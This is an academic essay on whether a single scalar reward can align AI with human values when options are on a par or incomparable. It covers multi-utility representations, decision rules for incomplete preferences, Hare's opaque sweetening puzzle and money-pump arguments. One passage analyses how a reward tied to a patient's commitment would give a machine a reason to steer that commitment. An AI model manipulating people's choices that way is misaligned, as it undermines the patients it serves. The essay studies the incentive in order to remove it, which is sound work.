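A reward that ranks B above A+ when neither plan is better seems mistaken. Several writers on AI go further and conclude that no system with a single reward can be aligned, meaning that its goals can't properly agree with human values.

### From parity to misalignment

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, accepts Chang's view that some options are on a par and draws a conclusion about machines. We can set out the argument in four steps:

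1. Some options are on a par.
2. A scalar objective ranks every pair of options as better, worse or equally good.
3. An aligned objective must match the true ranking of the options.
4. So no scalar objective is aligned.

The argument that an incomplete ranking rules out scalar reward works equally well whether some options are on a par, as Chang holds, or incomparable. It fails if choices are hard only because we don't know which option is better, since some scalar would then match the true ranking, even if nobody knew which one. On Broome's view, "better" is vague, and a scalar based on one way of making it precise neither definitely matches the true ranking nor definitely fails to.

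Goodman mainly criticizes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines start out uncertain about what people value and infer people's reward functions from their choices. Goodman replies that people don't have anything like a reward function. If Alice picks apple pie over lemon sorbet, the usual inference is that she finds the pie at least as tasty, but she may find the two on a par. On Chang's account, she may also have settled the matter by committing to the pie, which would have created part of her reason for choosing it.

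Goodman also cites research in which people's preferences depend on how the researcher asks. People can give systematically different answers when they choose between two things than when they put a price on each. This is good evidence that people don't always have a finished ranking in their heads. It is weaker evidence for parity, because somebody who is merely confused about two options could answer the same way.

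Goodman's example is an algorithm that recommends job candidates and has to be fair to men and women. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, and Kleinberg and colleagues proved that three attractive conditions generally can't hold together. One is calibration: of the women whom the algorithm gives a 70 per cent chance of being good candidates, 70 per cent should turn out to be good, and likewise for men. The other two require equal average scores for men and women within certain groups. Goodman concludes that some definitions are on a par and that only people can commit to one. But even if no algorithm can satisfy every condition, one compromise may still be best. Length of life and independence also conflict, yet some treatment plans are plainly better than others. Goodman also allows that engineers can build a definition into an AI system once people have committed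 to it, so on Goodman's own account a scalar objective can be acceptable, but only after that commitment.

### Plural values and missing weights

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from Berlin's pluralism. A utility function puts all outcomes in one order, and Spizzirri thinks pluralism implies that no such order exists. Designers who write a utility function anyway have to weight the values arbitrarily, switch between orders in a way that breaks transitivity, or leave some values out. Spizzirri adds that a machine like Russell's can be uncertain about which utility function a person has, but can't represent the possibility that the person has none.

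The point about uncertainty seems right, because giving each of several complete rankings a probability and averaging them produces another complete ranking. The step from pluralism to an incomplete ranking is less secure, because values without a common measure may still allow a complete one. Spizzirri makes the stronger claim that "there is no right weighting to know", and supports it with the case of a content moderator who must balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy. In some conflicts, every weighting sacrifices something that matters, but a right choice can involve a real loss, so this doesn't show that the options lack a ranking.

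Spizzirri argues that plural values are only part of the problem. Data about what people choose can't establish what they ought to choose, and AI systems change the world that their specified values were written for. The objection therefore applies to any specification that nobody revises, including a fixed incomplete ranking.

The legal scholar Allan McCay makes a more cautious version of the argument in *Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, which presents his 2025 article in the journal *AI & Society*. He suggests that incommensurable values may slow the automation of legal work, where justice can conflict with efficiency, and that they make alignment harder, though he doesn't claim that they make it impossible. He wants models that recognise when they face a choice between such values. A later post, *An incommensurability benchmark*, proposes measuring whether models get better at responding to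 these conflicts.

A commenter on McCay's post objected that nobody should be certain that two options are incomparable. If incomparability gives no reason to choose either option, the commenter argued, then any chance that they are comparable should decide the choice. This is a reason to choose as if there were a ranking, not evidence that there is one. It also helps only if the person choosing has some view about which option would be better if they were comparable.

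Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, starts from theorems about the value of populations. Several appealing principles together imply a cycle, in which each population is better than the next and the last is better than the first, so no complete and transitive ranking can satisfy all the principles. Eckersley therefore suggests that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives use an objective that leaves some comparisons open, or one that assigns probabilities to different rankings.

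A designer can't avoid the paradox by leaving just one comparison open in an otherwise complete ranking. Suppose the principles make W better than X, X better than Y, Y better than Z, and Z better than W. If we keep the first three judgements and try to leave the fourth comparison open, transitivity still makes W better than Z, which contradicts the fourth judgement. Eckersley proves that at least two comparisons in any such cycle have to stay open.

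### A set of utility functions

*Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) recounts that von Neumann and Morgenstern, who proved the theorem that scalar rewards rely on, already called it "very dubious" whether the completeness axiom was an appropriate idealisation. They thought a theory without it would need a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they didn't develop one.

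Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved the theorem that gives this idea a precise form. It represents a person's preferences by a set U of utility functions. For any two lotteries p and q,

p is weakly preferred to q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where E_p(u) is the expected utility of p according to the function u. If two functions in the set disagree about which lottery is better, the person has a preferential gap between them.

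Preferences have such a representation exactly when they satisfy transitivity, independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity. This form requires that if each lottery in one sequence is weakly preferred to its counterpart in another, and both sequences approach a limit, then the first limit is weakly preferred to the second. The theorem also assumes that the set of outcomes is compact, which is true of any finite set. Ordinary expected utility is the case where one function is enough.

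For the treatment plans, suppose that every weight on length of life from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable, with independence getting the rest.

| Plan | Weight 0.4 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.6 | 6 | 6.4 |
| B | 6.4 | 6 | 5.6 |
| A+ | 5.8 | 6.25 | 6.7 |

A+ beats A at every weight, so the patient prefers A+. A+ beats B only when the weight on length is above about 0.47, so A+ and B are unranked relative to each other, as are A and B. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument, and no single scalar can reproduce it.

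The set still ranks many plans that differ in both values. A plan that scored 6.5 for both length and independence would score 6.5 overall at every weight, which is more than A or B ever scores, so the patient would prefer it to both.

There are infinitely many weights between 0.4 and 0.6, but the two at the ends are enough to represent the preferences. A plan's score at any weight in between is a weighted average of its scores at the ends, so if one plan is at least as good as another at both ends, it is at least as good at every weight in between. More generally, Dubra and colleagues show in a 2002 draft of their paper that two sets of functions represent the same preferences exactly when we can build, or approximate as closely as we like, every function in each set from functions in the other. The permitted steps are adding functions together, multiplying them by non-negative numbers,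 and adding constants.

### One scalar that respects every preference

A designer limited to one function can still follow Aumann's original approach, which was to look for a function that scores one lottery higher than another whenever the person prefers it, and scores them equally whenever the person is indifferent. Economists call this an Aumann utility. If the person prefers A+ to A, then A+ scores higher, but A+ can also score higher than B without the person preferring A+ to B.

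Dubra and colleagues also prove in their draft that such a function exists under the conditions of the multi-utility theorem. They add up functions from the set, scaled so that the sum stays finite. If the person prefers one lottery to another, no function ranks the preferred lottery lower and at least one ranks it higher, so it comes out higher in the sum. For the treatment plans, averaging the functions at 0.4 and 0.6 gives the function at 0.5, the equal weighting from before.

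Aumann published a correction in 1964 because one theorem in the original paper was false as stated. The corrected theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or if the continuity assumption is stronger. The ranking of treatment plans meets the first condition because the functions at 0.4 and 0.6 define it.

An agent that maximises an Aumann utility always chooses a maximal option, meaning that no available option is preferred to it. If the patient preferred another available plan to B, that plan would have a higher score than B, so the agent would not choose B. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, describes this guarantee as the main attraction of Aumann's approach.

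Not every weight in the range gives the guarantee. Plan C scores 10 for length and 3 for independence. With a weight of exactly 0.4, C and A+ both score 5.8, and at every higher weight C scores more. Under Dubra and colleagues' definition, the patient therefore prefers C. But an agent with a weight of 0.4 is indifferent, so it might choose A+ if those were the only two plans on offer. Any weight strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 avoids this mistake. Evren studies a different representation, in which the person prefers one option only if every function ranks it strictly higher. Under that definition, C and A+ would be another gap in the ranking, and choosing either would be fine.

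### An option that no weight picks

Choosing by a single weight always selects a maximal option, but there are some maximal options that no weight selects. One example has three options that score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4.5, 4.5) on two values, with the same range of weights on the first value.

| Option | Weight 0.4 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| (0, 10) | 6 | 5 | 4 |
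| (4.5, 4.5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Even lottery between (10, 0) and (0, 10) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The balanced option is maximal among the three because neither extreme option outscores it at every weight. It beats (10, 0) at a weight of 0.4 and (0, 10) at 0.6. But it is never the best, because at every weight one of the extreme options scores at least 5.

This is because an even lottery between the extremes (last row) scores 5 at every weight, so it is better than the balanced option. Any Aumann utility must also rank the lottery higher. Since the lottery's score is the average of the two extremes' scores, at least one extreme must score higher than the balanced option. This holds for every scalar that respects the ranking of lotteries, whether or not it comes from one of the weights.

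If the agent can toss a coin between the extremes, the balanced option isn't maximal, so a scalar agent is right not to choose it. Evren proves that when every mixture of the available lotteries is also available, the maximal options are exactly those that score highest on some function, provided the set is of the kind Evren studies. If no coin toss is available, all three options are permissible and a scalar agent will never choose the balanced one, although the option it does choose is still permissible.

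Many people would feel that the balanced option is better than the lottery, since the lottery is certain to leave them with none of one value. They would then disagree with how all these functions treat risk. They could instead score each outcome by the lower of its two numbers, which gives 0 for both outcomes of the lottery, and so for the lottery itself, and 4.5 for the balanced option. This score is also a single scalar, but the lottery ranks higher under every weight in the original range. Someone who adopts the new score has therefore changed their ranking, not found a better way to represent the old one.

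### Is reward enough?

A dispute between two groups of AI researchers has the same structure. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. In their example, an agent that gets 1 point for each round pebble it collects may have to learn to classify pebbles, understand tides, use tools and persuade people to help. They also wrote that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives".

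In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that weighted sums miss some of the best compromises. A policy can be undominated, meaning that no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on one, yet not score best under any weights. These policies lie where the curve of possible trade-offs bends inwards, as it does at (4.5, 4.5). *Why General Alignment Fails at the Edge*, a chapter of *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026), repeats the point under the name "scalar fallacy" and adds that in a weighted sum a high helpfulness score can offset a severe safety violation.

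These are good objections to weighted sums, but a scalar needn't be a weighted sum, as the lower-score rule shows. In a follow-up post, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley accept that a designer can combine objectives in other ways, but argue that this makes learning harder. Suppose the agent should maximise one objective as long as a second reaches a threshold. Its total on the second objective may pass the threshold and later fall below it, so nobody can score the combination until the task ends. In their version, the agent gets no reward before then. A designer could instead reward the agent at each step with the change in the combined score, as with the lower-score rule, but the agent would still have more to remember and a signal that is harder to learn from. In their work on preventing side effects, Vamplew and colleagues found that for some problems, tuning a single-objective agent until it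 was safe took much more time and effort.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Animals have separate drives for food, water, company and the avoidance of pain, and these work on different timescales, since pain requires an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. Hamidi and Deacon, who also criticize the reward hypothesis, don't think this is enough to rule out scalar reward. A fixed function can combine many drives into one number, and if the importance of food depends on how hungry the animal is, hunger can be included in the state used to calculate the reward. They think the problem is the form of some drives, such as limits that the animal must not exceed, and they cite a proof by Miura that vector rewards can express more than scalar ones.

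Vamplew and colleagues want agents to receive a vector reward, which lists a separate number for each objective, and a utility function, which the agent uses to turn the list into one number when it chooses. So their agents still end up with a complete ranking. Richard Sutton once told them that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem", and their disagreement with him is largely about whether to combine the objectives before the agent learns or afterwards. The answer matters to engineers, but it doesn't show whether values can be completely ranked.

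### Vector rewards and Pareto sets

A vector reward leaves gaps in the ranking if nobody supplies the utility function. The agent can then rank one option above another only if the first dominates the second. The undominated options form the Pareto set. Of the plans A, B, A+ and C, only A is outside this set, because A+ gives a longer life with the same independence.

This ranking is also a multi-utility ranking, with weights from 0 to 1. Its Pareto set is usually too large to be much help. For example, a plan that scored 8.1 for independence and 0 for length of life would be in the set, because no other plan scores as high for independence. But B is better than that plan at every weight between 0.4 and 0.6, so restricting the weights to that range removes it. The restriction also removes A+, which leaves only B and C as maximal options.

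More objectives make the problem worse. If two plans get unrelated scores and never tie, the chance that one dominates the other is 1 in 2 with two objectives and halves with each further objective, falling to 1 in 512 with ten. A doctor who rated plans on ten scales and used only dominance could hardly ever rule one out.

Spizzirri raises a different objection. A Pareto set can represent several values without weighing them, but an agent has to pick one option from it, and that requires a weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human decision. This is true of any incomplete ranking, including one based on the narrower range of weights, and decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing among maximal options. The objection does show that switching to vectors doesn't by itself improve an agent's choices.

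### Four meanings of matching the ranking

Goodman's argument depends on the premise that an aligned objective must match the true ranking. A patient who asks a machine for help might want any of four things, and not all of them require the objective to match that ranking.

The patient may only want the machine to choose permissibly. If a choice is permissible whenever nothing available is better, as Amartya Sen holds, then a well-chosen scalar is enough, by Aumann's result. Chang holds more strictly that choosing arbitrarily between options on a par is never intrinsically permissible. But she also considers it rational to drift into one of them, and Wang doubts that arbitrary picking is wrong in every hard choice. The reader's objection to McCay is also sound here. If both options are permissible when they are incomparable, then it does no harm to follow whichever ranking would hold if they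 were comparable.

Sometimes the patient wants the machine to represent the ranking itself, for instance to explain to a relative why both plans are reasonable. Here Goodman is right, and a single scalar on the plans fails. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make this criticism of models of human preferences in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Their example is a person choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They suggest vectors or ranges of utility, which can show where the ranking has gaps. They also think people's choices are best modelled in three stages. The person evaluates the options by each value, combines the evaluations as far as possible, and then decides, even if some comparisons remain open. They admit that utility functions are useful partly because they are compact,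 and that any replacement should be compact too.

The patient may also want the machine to report that a choice is hard, but it can't determine this from the difference between two scores alone. With equal weights, A+ scores 0.25 more than either A or B, yet the choice between A+ and A is easy and the choice between A+ and B is hard. An agent that keeps the separate ratings and the range of weights can distinguish these cases. Vamplew and colleagues describe a factory where a parrot gets loose. The system recognises the parrot as an animal but has never had to weigh animal safety against human safety, damage and production. They want the system to detect that it is too uncertain about the trade-off and ask a responsible person, or shut down safely if nobody is available and there is time.

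Finally, the patient may want the machine to stay open to a later commitment. If the patient commits to independence next week, B may become the plan they have most reason to choose. A scalar that depends only on length and independence can't change in response. One that also depends on the patient's commitment can, but it may give the machine a reason to influence that commitment. Suppose the available plans are A+ and B, and the weight on length becomes 0.6 if the patient commits to length and 0.4 if they commit to independence. The machine then scores 6.7 by providing A+ to a patient committed to length, but only 6.4 by providing B to a patient committed to independence, so it has a reason to steer the patient towards length. Giving the machine 1 point instead for following whichever commitment the patient makes removes that reason, unless one commitment is easier to follow than the other.

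### Scoring what the machine does

The reward for following a commitment doesn't rank the plans at all. It scores the machine's behaviour, and so can a reward for recognising hard choices. Suppose a machine is offered two plans at a time and may recommend one of them or flag the choice as hard. During training, it earns the following points:

| Plans on offer | Recommend the first | Recommend the second | Flag |
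|---|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A+ and B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A machine that maximises this reward recommends A+ over A and flags the other two choices. Its behaviour matches the incomplete ranking exactly, even though the reward is a single number. The reward ranks responses within each situation but does not determine whether A is better than B.

A system trained on a scalar doesn't have to rank every pair of options, which Goodman overlooks. Goodman points out that every machine learning system needs an objective function that turns its results into a single number. But in supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, that number measures how far the program's answers are from the correct labels, and the correct label for a pair of plans can be "on a par". When the purpose of a system is to pick the best option for somebody, Goodman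 treats the objective as a utility function over the options, and the argument works for such systems.

Somebody still has to decide which choices to label as hard, and the reward introduces a different trade-off. Suppose the machine knows which plan is better if the choice is easy, but is unsure whether it is easy. With the points in the table, it does best to flag the choice when the chance that it is hard is above one half. If recommending a plan in a hard choice lost 3 points instead of earning none, it would do best to flag when that chance was above one fifth. The designer has to decide how many needless flags are as bad as one overlooked hard choice, and people may find that comparison hard too. Experiments would have to show whether a machine trained this way still leaves hard choices unranked in new situations.

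### The same trade-off every time

Critics can grant that a scalar reward leads to permissible choices and still object to using the same weights every time. Suppose a designer sets the weight on length at 0.5, and the machine then advises the same patient about every treatment for the rest of their life. Each choice is permissible, but all of them make the same trade-off, and nobody had a better reason to choose 0.5 than 0.45. Spizzirri's complaint that there are no correct weights is most persuasive here, because the designer has turned a range of reasonable answers into a single policy.

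A fixed weight also gives small improvements too much influence. With equal weights, A and B both score 6, so the slightest improvement to A would make the machine choose A every time, even though B would still be permissible.

One advantage of this consistency is that the machine would never turn down A+ for B and then swap B for A, whereas a person who moves between reasonable weights can. The range of reasonable weights also doesn't make it wrong to settle on one, just as a person isn't wrong to care somewhat more about independence than their neighbour does. The problem is that the patient didn't choose the weight the machine uses.

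Vamplew and colleagues make a similar point about engineers, who usually aren't ethicists or lawyers and may not bear responsibility for what a system does. They propose that the agent first learn good policies for many trade-offs. Somebody then selects one, and an overseer reviews the results and can select another without retraining the agent. The selected policy still follows a single utility function while it runs. But a patient who commits to independence could move the weight on length to 0.45 and get B instead of A+, and could move it back after changing their mind.

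## Decision rules for incomplete preferences

An agent that keeps a range of weights still has to choose when the best option depends on the weight. In the earlier example, where the weight on length of life ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, the doctor now adds a compromise, plan D.

| Plan | Length of life | Independence | Weight 0.4 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 5.6 | 6 | 6.4 |
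| A+ | 8.5 | 4 | 5.8 | 6.25 | 6.7 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 6 | 5.6 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

As before, A+ beats A at every weight, and every other pair is a preferential gap.

### Four ways to choose a plan

Amartya Sen permits the choice of any maximal option. He contrasts maximal options with optimal ones, which are at least as good as every alternative. None of the four plans is optimal, so an agent that insists on an optimal plan can't choose. Sen's rule lets it choose A+, B or D, which are all maximal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that gaps are much less of a threat to justified choice under this rule.

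The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, which permits an option only if it scores highest on at least one admissible utility function. B scores highest at weights below about 0.47 and A+ at weights above that. D never scores highest, so Levi's rule excludes it.

The two rules treat D differently because Sen's compares options in pairs, while Levi's depends on the whole menu. Levi's rule permits D when the only alternative is A+ or the only alternative is B, and excludes it only when both are available. A patient who wants D could fairly object that there is no plan they ought to prefer to it. In Levi's favour, D isn't the best plan by any standard the patient accepts. If the patient can toss a coin between A+ and B, D is also no longer maximal, because the toss scores at least 6.1 at every weight.

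The economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule that treats the current situation as the default. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) calls it the inertia condition. Under this rule, an agent leaves its default option for another if and only if it prefers the other. A patient on plan D stays there, while a patient on plan A would move to A+ but not to B. Because every move is an improvement, an agent with transitive preferences can never end up with something worse than it started with through a series of moves. But four patients with the same values can end up on three different plans because they started on different ones, so whoever sets the default has a lot of influence. The rule also needs a supplement when the agent prefers several options to the default. If the default is no treatment, for example, the rule doesn't determine which of A+, B and D to take.

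An agent can also choose at random among the maximal options. People may do something like this themselves. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* cites research in which a two-stage procedure explains much of human choice: people first narrow the options to the maximal ones, then apply a secondary criterion, often with some randomness. Across many patients, a random agent avoids making the same trade-off every time. (Chang, as before, objects to coin tosses between options on a par.)

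However, randomising over all the maximal plans can give a lower expected score than randomising over only some of them. If the agent picks A+, B or D with equal chances, its expected score is about 6.07 at a weight of 0.4 and 6.1 at a weight of 0.6. A coin toss between A+ and B has a higher expected score at every weight. The agent can avoid this problem by drawing a weight at random and choosing the plan that scores highest at that weight. If every weight in the range is equally likely, it chooses A+ about 65 per cent of the time, B about 35 per cent, and D never.

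Some theorists prefer to complete the ranking cautiously. A cautious agent ranks plans by their lowest score at any admissible weight, so it chooses D, whose lowest score of 6 is the highest of the four. But this rule can overlook a preference. The patient prefers plan C from the earlier example to A+, yet the rule ranks them equally because both have a lowest score of 5.8. The agent could instead follow its preferences where it has them and use the lowest score only where it has none. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* points out that, for a broad class of models, completions that respect every preference in this way violate continuity.

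### The bonus in the box

All these rules need a ranking of gambles to handle risk, and philosophers disagree about how to rank gambles when the agent's preferences don't rank the prizes against each other. The standard example comes from *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010). You have no preference between two items, A and B, and adding a dollar to either one doesn't change that. Somebody tosses a coin to decide which item goes in which of two closed boxes, then adds a dollar to the left box. You may take one box.

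| Coin | Left box | Right box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | A and a dollar | B |
| Tails | B and a dollar | A |

If the coin landed heads, you don't prefer the left prize to the right one, because a dollar doesn't settle the choice between A and B. If it landed tails, you don't prefer the left prize either. So you can be certain that the left box doesn't hold a prize you prefer to the one in the right box.

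Now take any utility function u that respects your preferences. It ranks A with a dollar above A, and B with a dollar above B, so

½u(A and a dollar) + ½u(B and a dollar) > ½u(A) + ½u(B).

The left side is the expected utility of the left box, and the right side is that of the right box, so every admissible function favours the left box. The treatment plans give a numerical example. Let B+ be a version of B that scores 4 for length and 8.5 for independence. A gamble between A+ and B+ has an expected score of 6.25 at every weight, compared with 6 for a gamble between A and B.

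If the agent compares gambles by their expected utility under every admissible utility function, Sen's rule, Levi's rule and random choice all require the left box. Under Bewley's rule, an agent holding the right box would swap. Anyone who thinks the dollar is optional therefore has to compare gambles in some other way.

### Why you should take the dollar, and why you might not have to

Hare gave arguments for both answers but leaned towards taking the dollar. One argument for taking it is that you know of a consideration in favour of the left box, the dollar, and of none in favour of the right. Hare also compares the case with a simpler one, where a coin decides whether a single box holds A or B, and you can take the box with a dollar or without it. There you should obviously take the dollar. In both cases, you are choosing between an even chance of A or B with a dollar and the same chance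 without it. If only the possible outcomes and their probabilities matter, you should take the dollar in the original case too.

Hare's theory, prospectism, builds on this and has the same form as Levi's rule. Under prospectism, an action is permissible if and only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one way of completing your preferences.

The opposing argument appeals to full information. If you could look inside the boxes, you would have no preference between them, however the coin had landed. It seems odd that you must have a preference now when you know that you would lose it by looking. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield defends a related idea about value, that the point of choosing well under uncertainty is to get better outcomes. Here you know that the left box won't give you a better outcome than the right one.

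In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2014) argue from a principle they call Competitiveness, which says that competitive actions are always permissible. An action is competitive if, however the world turns out, its result is no worse than the result of any alternative. When there are two boxes, choosing either one is competitive. In the one-box case, leaving the dollar is not, because whichever item is inside, you get something worse than you could have had. For Bales and colleagues, this explains why taking the dollar is required in the one-box case and optional in the other.

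They also argue against Hare's first argument with a case about a charity. Your house has burnt down, and a charity tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets a voucher for a casual clothes shop. If the coin lands heads, the casual voucher goes in the left box and the charity adds a suit to both boxes. However the coin lands, it adds a dollar to the right box. You would much rather have a suit and a casual voucher than anything that includes a suit-shop voucher. If you list the chances of each item separately, the boxes offer the same chances of each voucher and of the suit, and only the right box has a dollar. Yet you should take the left box, because it gives you an even chance of getting both a suit and a casual voucher.

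This shows that we can't always count reasons item by item. But it doesn't help much with Hare's own case, where the dollar is worth having whichever item comes with it. If the preference for the combination is strong enough, the left box in the charity case has higher expected utility on every admissible utility function, so comparing expected utilities gives the right answer there too.

Bales and colleagues have a further objection. Suppose a die replaces the coin, and A goes in the left box only on a six. In the one-box version, you should still take the dollar whatever the odds, but in the two-box version, prospectism now permits either box. They find this mismatch surprising. It seems less surprising to me because the left box probably holds B and the right box probably holds A, so you are close to choosing between A and B directly, and a dollar doesn't settle that choice.

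### Apples, oranges and poison

Francis and Gustafsson (2025) strengthen the case for taking the dollar in the most recent contribution, *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. They first reply to the argument from full information. Suppose one gamble gives A with a bonus on heads and plain A on tails, and another gives the reverse. You should be indifferent between them now, even though you know you'll prefer one once you see the coin. So you shouldn't always adopt an attitude just because you know you'd have it with full information. Anyone who thinks you should do so only when that attitude is a lack of preference has to explain why that case is special.

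They also answer Schoenfield's argument about outcomes. Suppose the two items are careers in law and poetry, where law pays better and poetry is more fulfilling. Each box has an even chance of containing each career, so the boxes are equal in expected fulfilment, but the left box is a dollar ahead in expected money. Money and fulfilment are all you care about in the outcomes, so the left box is ahead in total, even though neither career is better overall.

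Their main argument starts with a comparison that involves no gap. If a coin is fair, nobody minds whether they get an apple on heads and poison on tails or the reverse. They then consider four gambles over three equally likely states.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

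Each gamble differs from the next only by swapping a fruit and the poison between two states. You should therefore be indifferent at every step, and by transitivity between the first gamble and the last. By the sure-thing principle, a state in which two gambles have the same result shouldn't affect how you rank them. The first and last gambles both give poison in state 3, so we can ignore that state. One of them then gives an apple in state 1 and an orange in state 2, and the other gives the reverse. So you should be indifferent about which side of a coin brings which fruit, even if you can't rank apples against oranges.

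In Hare's case, it follows that you shouldn't mind if the right box's two items changed places, so that it held A on heads and B on tails. But the left box is a dollar better than this swapped box on both heads and tails, so you should take the left box. Ralf Bader had earlier reached the same verdict in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017). Someone who still thinks you may pass up the dollar has to reject transitivity, the sure-thing principle, or the indifference about poison, each of which is harder to give up than that view.

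Francis and Gustafsson also identify a problem for a stronger principle that Bales and colleagues find plausible. Under this principle, you must take a competitive action if the alternatives aren't competitive. Let A+ be better than A, and let there be a gap between B and each of them.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A+ | B | A |
| 2 | A | A+ | B |
| 3 | B | A | A+ |

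Gamble 1 has a better outcome than gamble 2 in the first state, and there is a preferential gap between their outcomes in the other two states. The stronger principle therefore requires you to choose gamble 1 over gamble 2. By the same reasoning, you must choose 2 over 3 and 3 over 1, so the requirements form a cycle.

Ranking gambles by expected utility is awkward too, because it can violate a principle called Negative Dominance. Under this principle, if you prefer one gamble to another, you must prefer at least one of its possible outcomes to at least one of the other's. But in the table of treatment plans, the patient prefers a toss between A+ and B to plan D, and doesn't prefer either A+ or B to D. Harvey Lederman proves in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes, they can't satisfy both Negative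 Dominance and the independence axiom. He takes this as a reason to look for a decision theory without independence. Ryan Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* builds another impossibility result on Hare's puzzle.

Francis and Gustafsson would give up Negative Dominance. Suppose you can choose between a job with $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday, and a gamble with an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the first job is better on average in both respects. You could sensibly prefer that job to the gamble without preferring it to either of the gamble's possible outcomes. The example is convincing for someone who values every extra dollar the same and every extra day the same, but less so for a patient who wants a balance and would object to averaging two lopsided plans.

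### A trade, another trade, and a loss

In the examples so far, a coin flip determines what the agent gets. Incomplete preferences can also cause trouble when an agent knows exactly what it is getting but makes several choices in a row.

In the simplest case, the agent gives up A+ for B and then swaps B for A. Sen's rule permits each swap, although together they leave the agent worse off. Bales and colleagues describe a version that repeats. The agent swaps A for B, pays ten cents to improve B to B+, swaps B+ for A, and starts again ten cents poorer. This is a money pump, and many people take it to show that incomplete preferences are irrational.

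The simple pump is unreliable because the agent may swap in these cases but doesn't have to. It might keep B at the second offer, and then the trader has only exchanged one item for another. Gustafsson concedes in *Money-Pump Arguments* that this makes the simple pump a poor way to exploit an agent. He also thinks an agent that foresees both offers can avoid the loss, but only by following a rule that exposes it to a better pump.

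He gets to the rule by asking where the mistake lies when an agent makes both swaps. It must lie in the first, because by the second A+ is gone and the agent doesn't prefer B to A. Whether the first swap was rational shouldn't depend on what the agent does later, so it was a mistake even if the agent goes on to keep B. The resulting rule, which we can call precaution, is that an agent shouldn't give up an option if doing so could leave it with a worse version of that option and couldn't get it anything it prefers.

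### Gustafsson's stronger pump

Suppose the agent starts with A and learns that a trader will make up to four offers, stopping as soon as the agent accepts one. The agent has no preference between A and B, and adding or subtracting a dollar or two from either would not give it one.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses | What precaution requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, minus $1 | Goes to offer 2 | Accept |
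| 2 | A, minus $2 | Goes to offer 3 | Either |
| 3 | B | Goes to offer 4 | Accept |
| 4 | B, minus $1 | Keeps A | Either |

The agent reasons backwards from offer 4, where there is a gap, so it might accept or refuse. Refusing offer 3 might leave it with B minus a dollar, which is worse than B, and couldn't get it anything it prefers to B, so precaution requires it to accept. That makes offer 2 a choice between A minus two dollars and B, which is another gap. Refusing offer 1 might leave the agent with A minus two dollars and couldn't get it anything it prefers to A minus one dollar. It therefore accepts offer 1 and pays a dollar for A, which it could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer.

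Unlike the simple pump, this one forces the agent's hand at the first step. It needs some assumptions:

- The agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account (backward induction).
- What it is rational to choose depends only on the options still open, and not on what the agent turned down earlier. Gustafsson calls this Decision-Tree Separability.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for what you could have kept for free.
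- If the gap between two options survives a slight worsening of one, it also survives some slight worsening of the other.
- If certain preferences would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, however unlikely that one is.

Precaution needs support from further claims, including that the rationality of a choice doesn't depend on what the agent later does. In 2025 Francis and Gustafsson acknowledged that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences. They also cited a newer paper by Gustafsson that gives a "behavioural" money pump for completeness.

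A natural objection is that the agent controls what it does at offer 4, so if it is sure that it will keep A, it has no reason to pay a dollar at offer 1 to avoid the choice. Gustafsson answers that his defence of precaution doesn't depend on what the agent expects to do, so the agent's confidence doesn't weaken it. To block the argument, the agent would need a reason to think that choosing B minus a dollar at offer 4 would be irrational. The only objection to that choice is that the agent has already refused B, and separability makes past refusals irrelevant.

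### Remembering what you turned down

Elliott Thornley rejects separability. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he points out that money-pump conclusions are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. He thinks an agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself from money pumps with a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one it earlier turned down.

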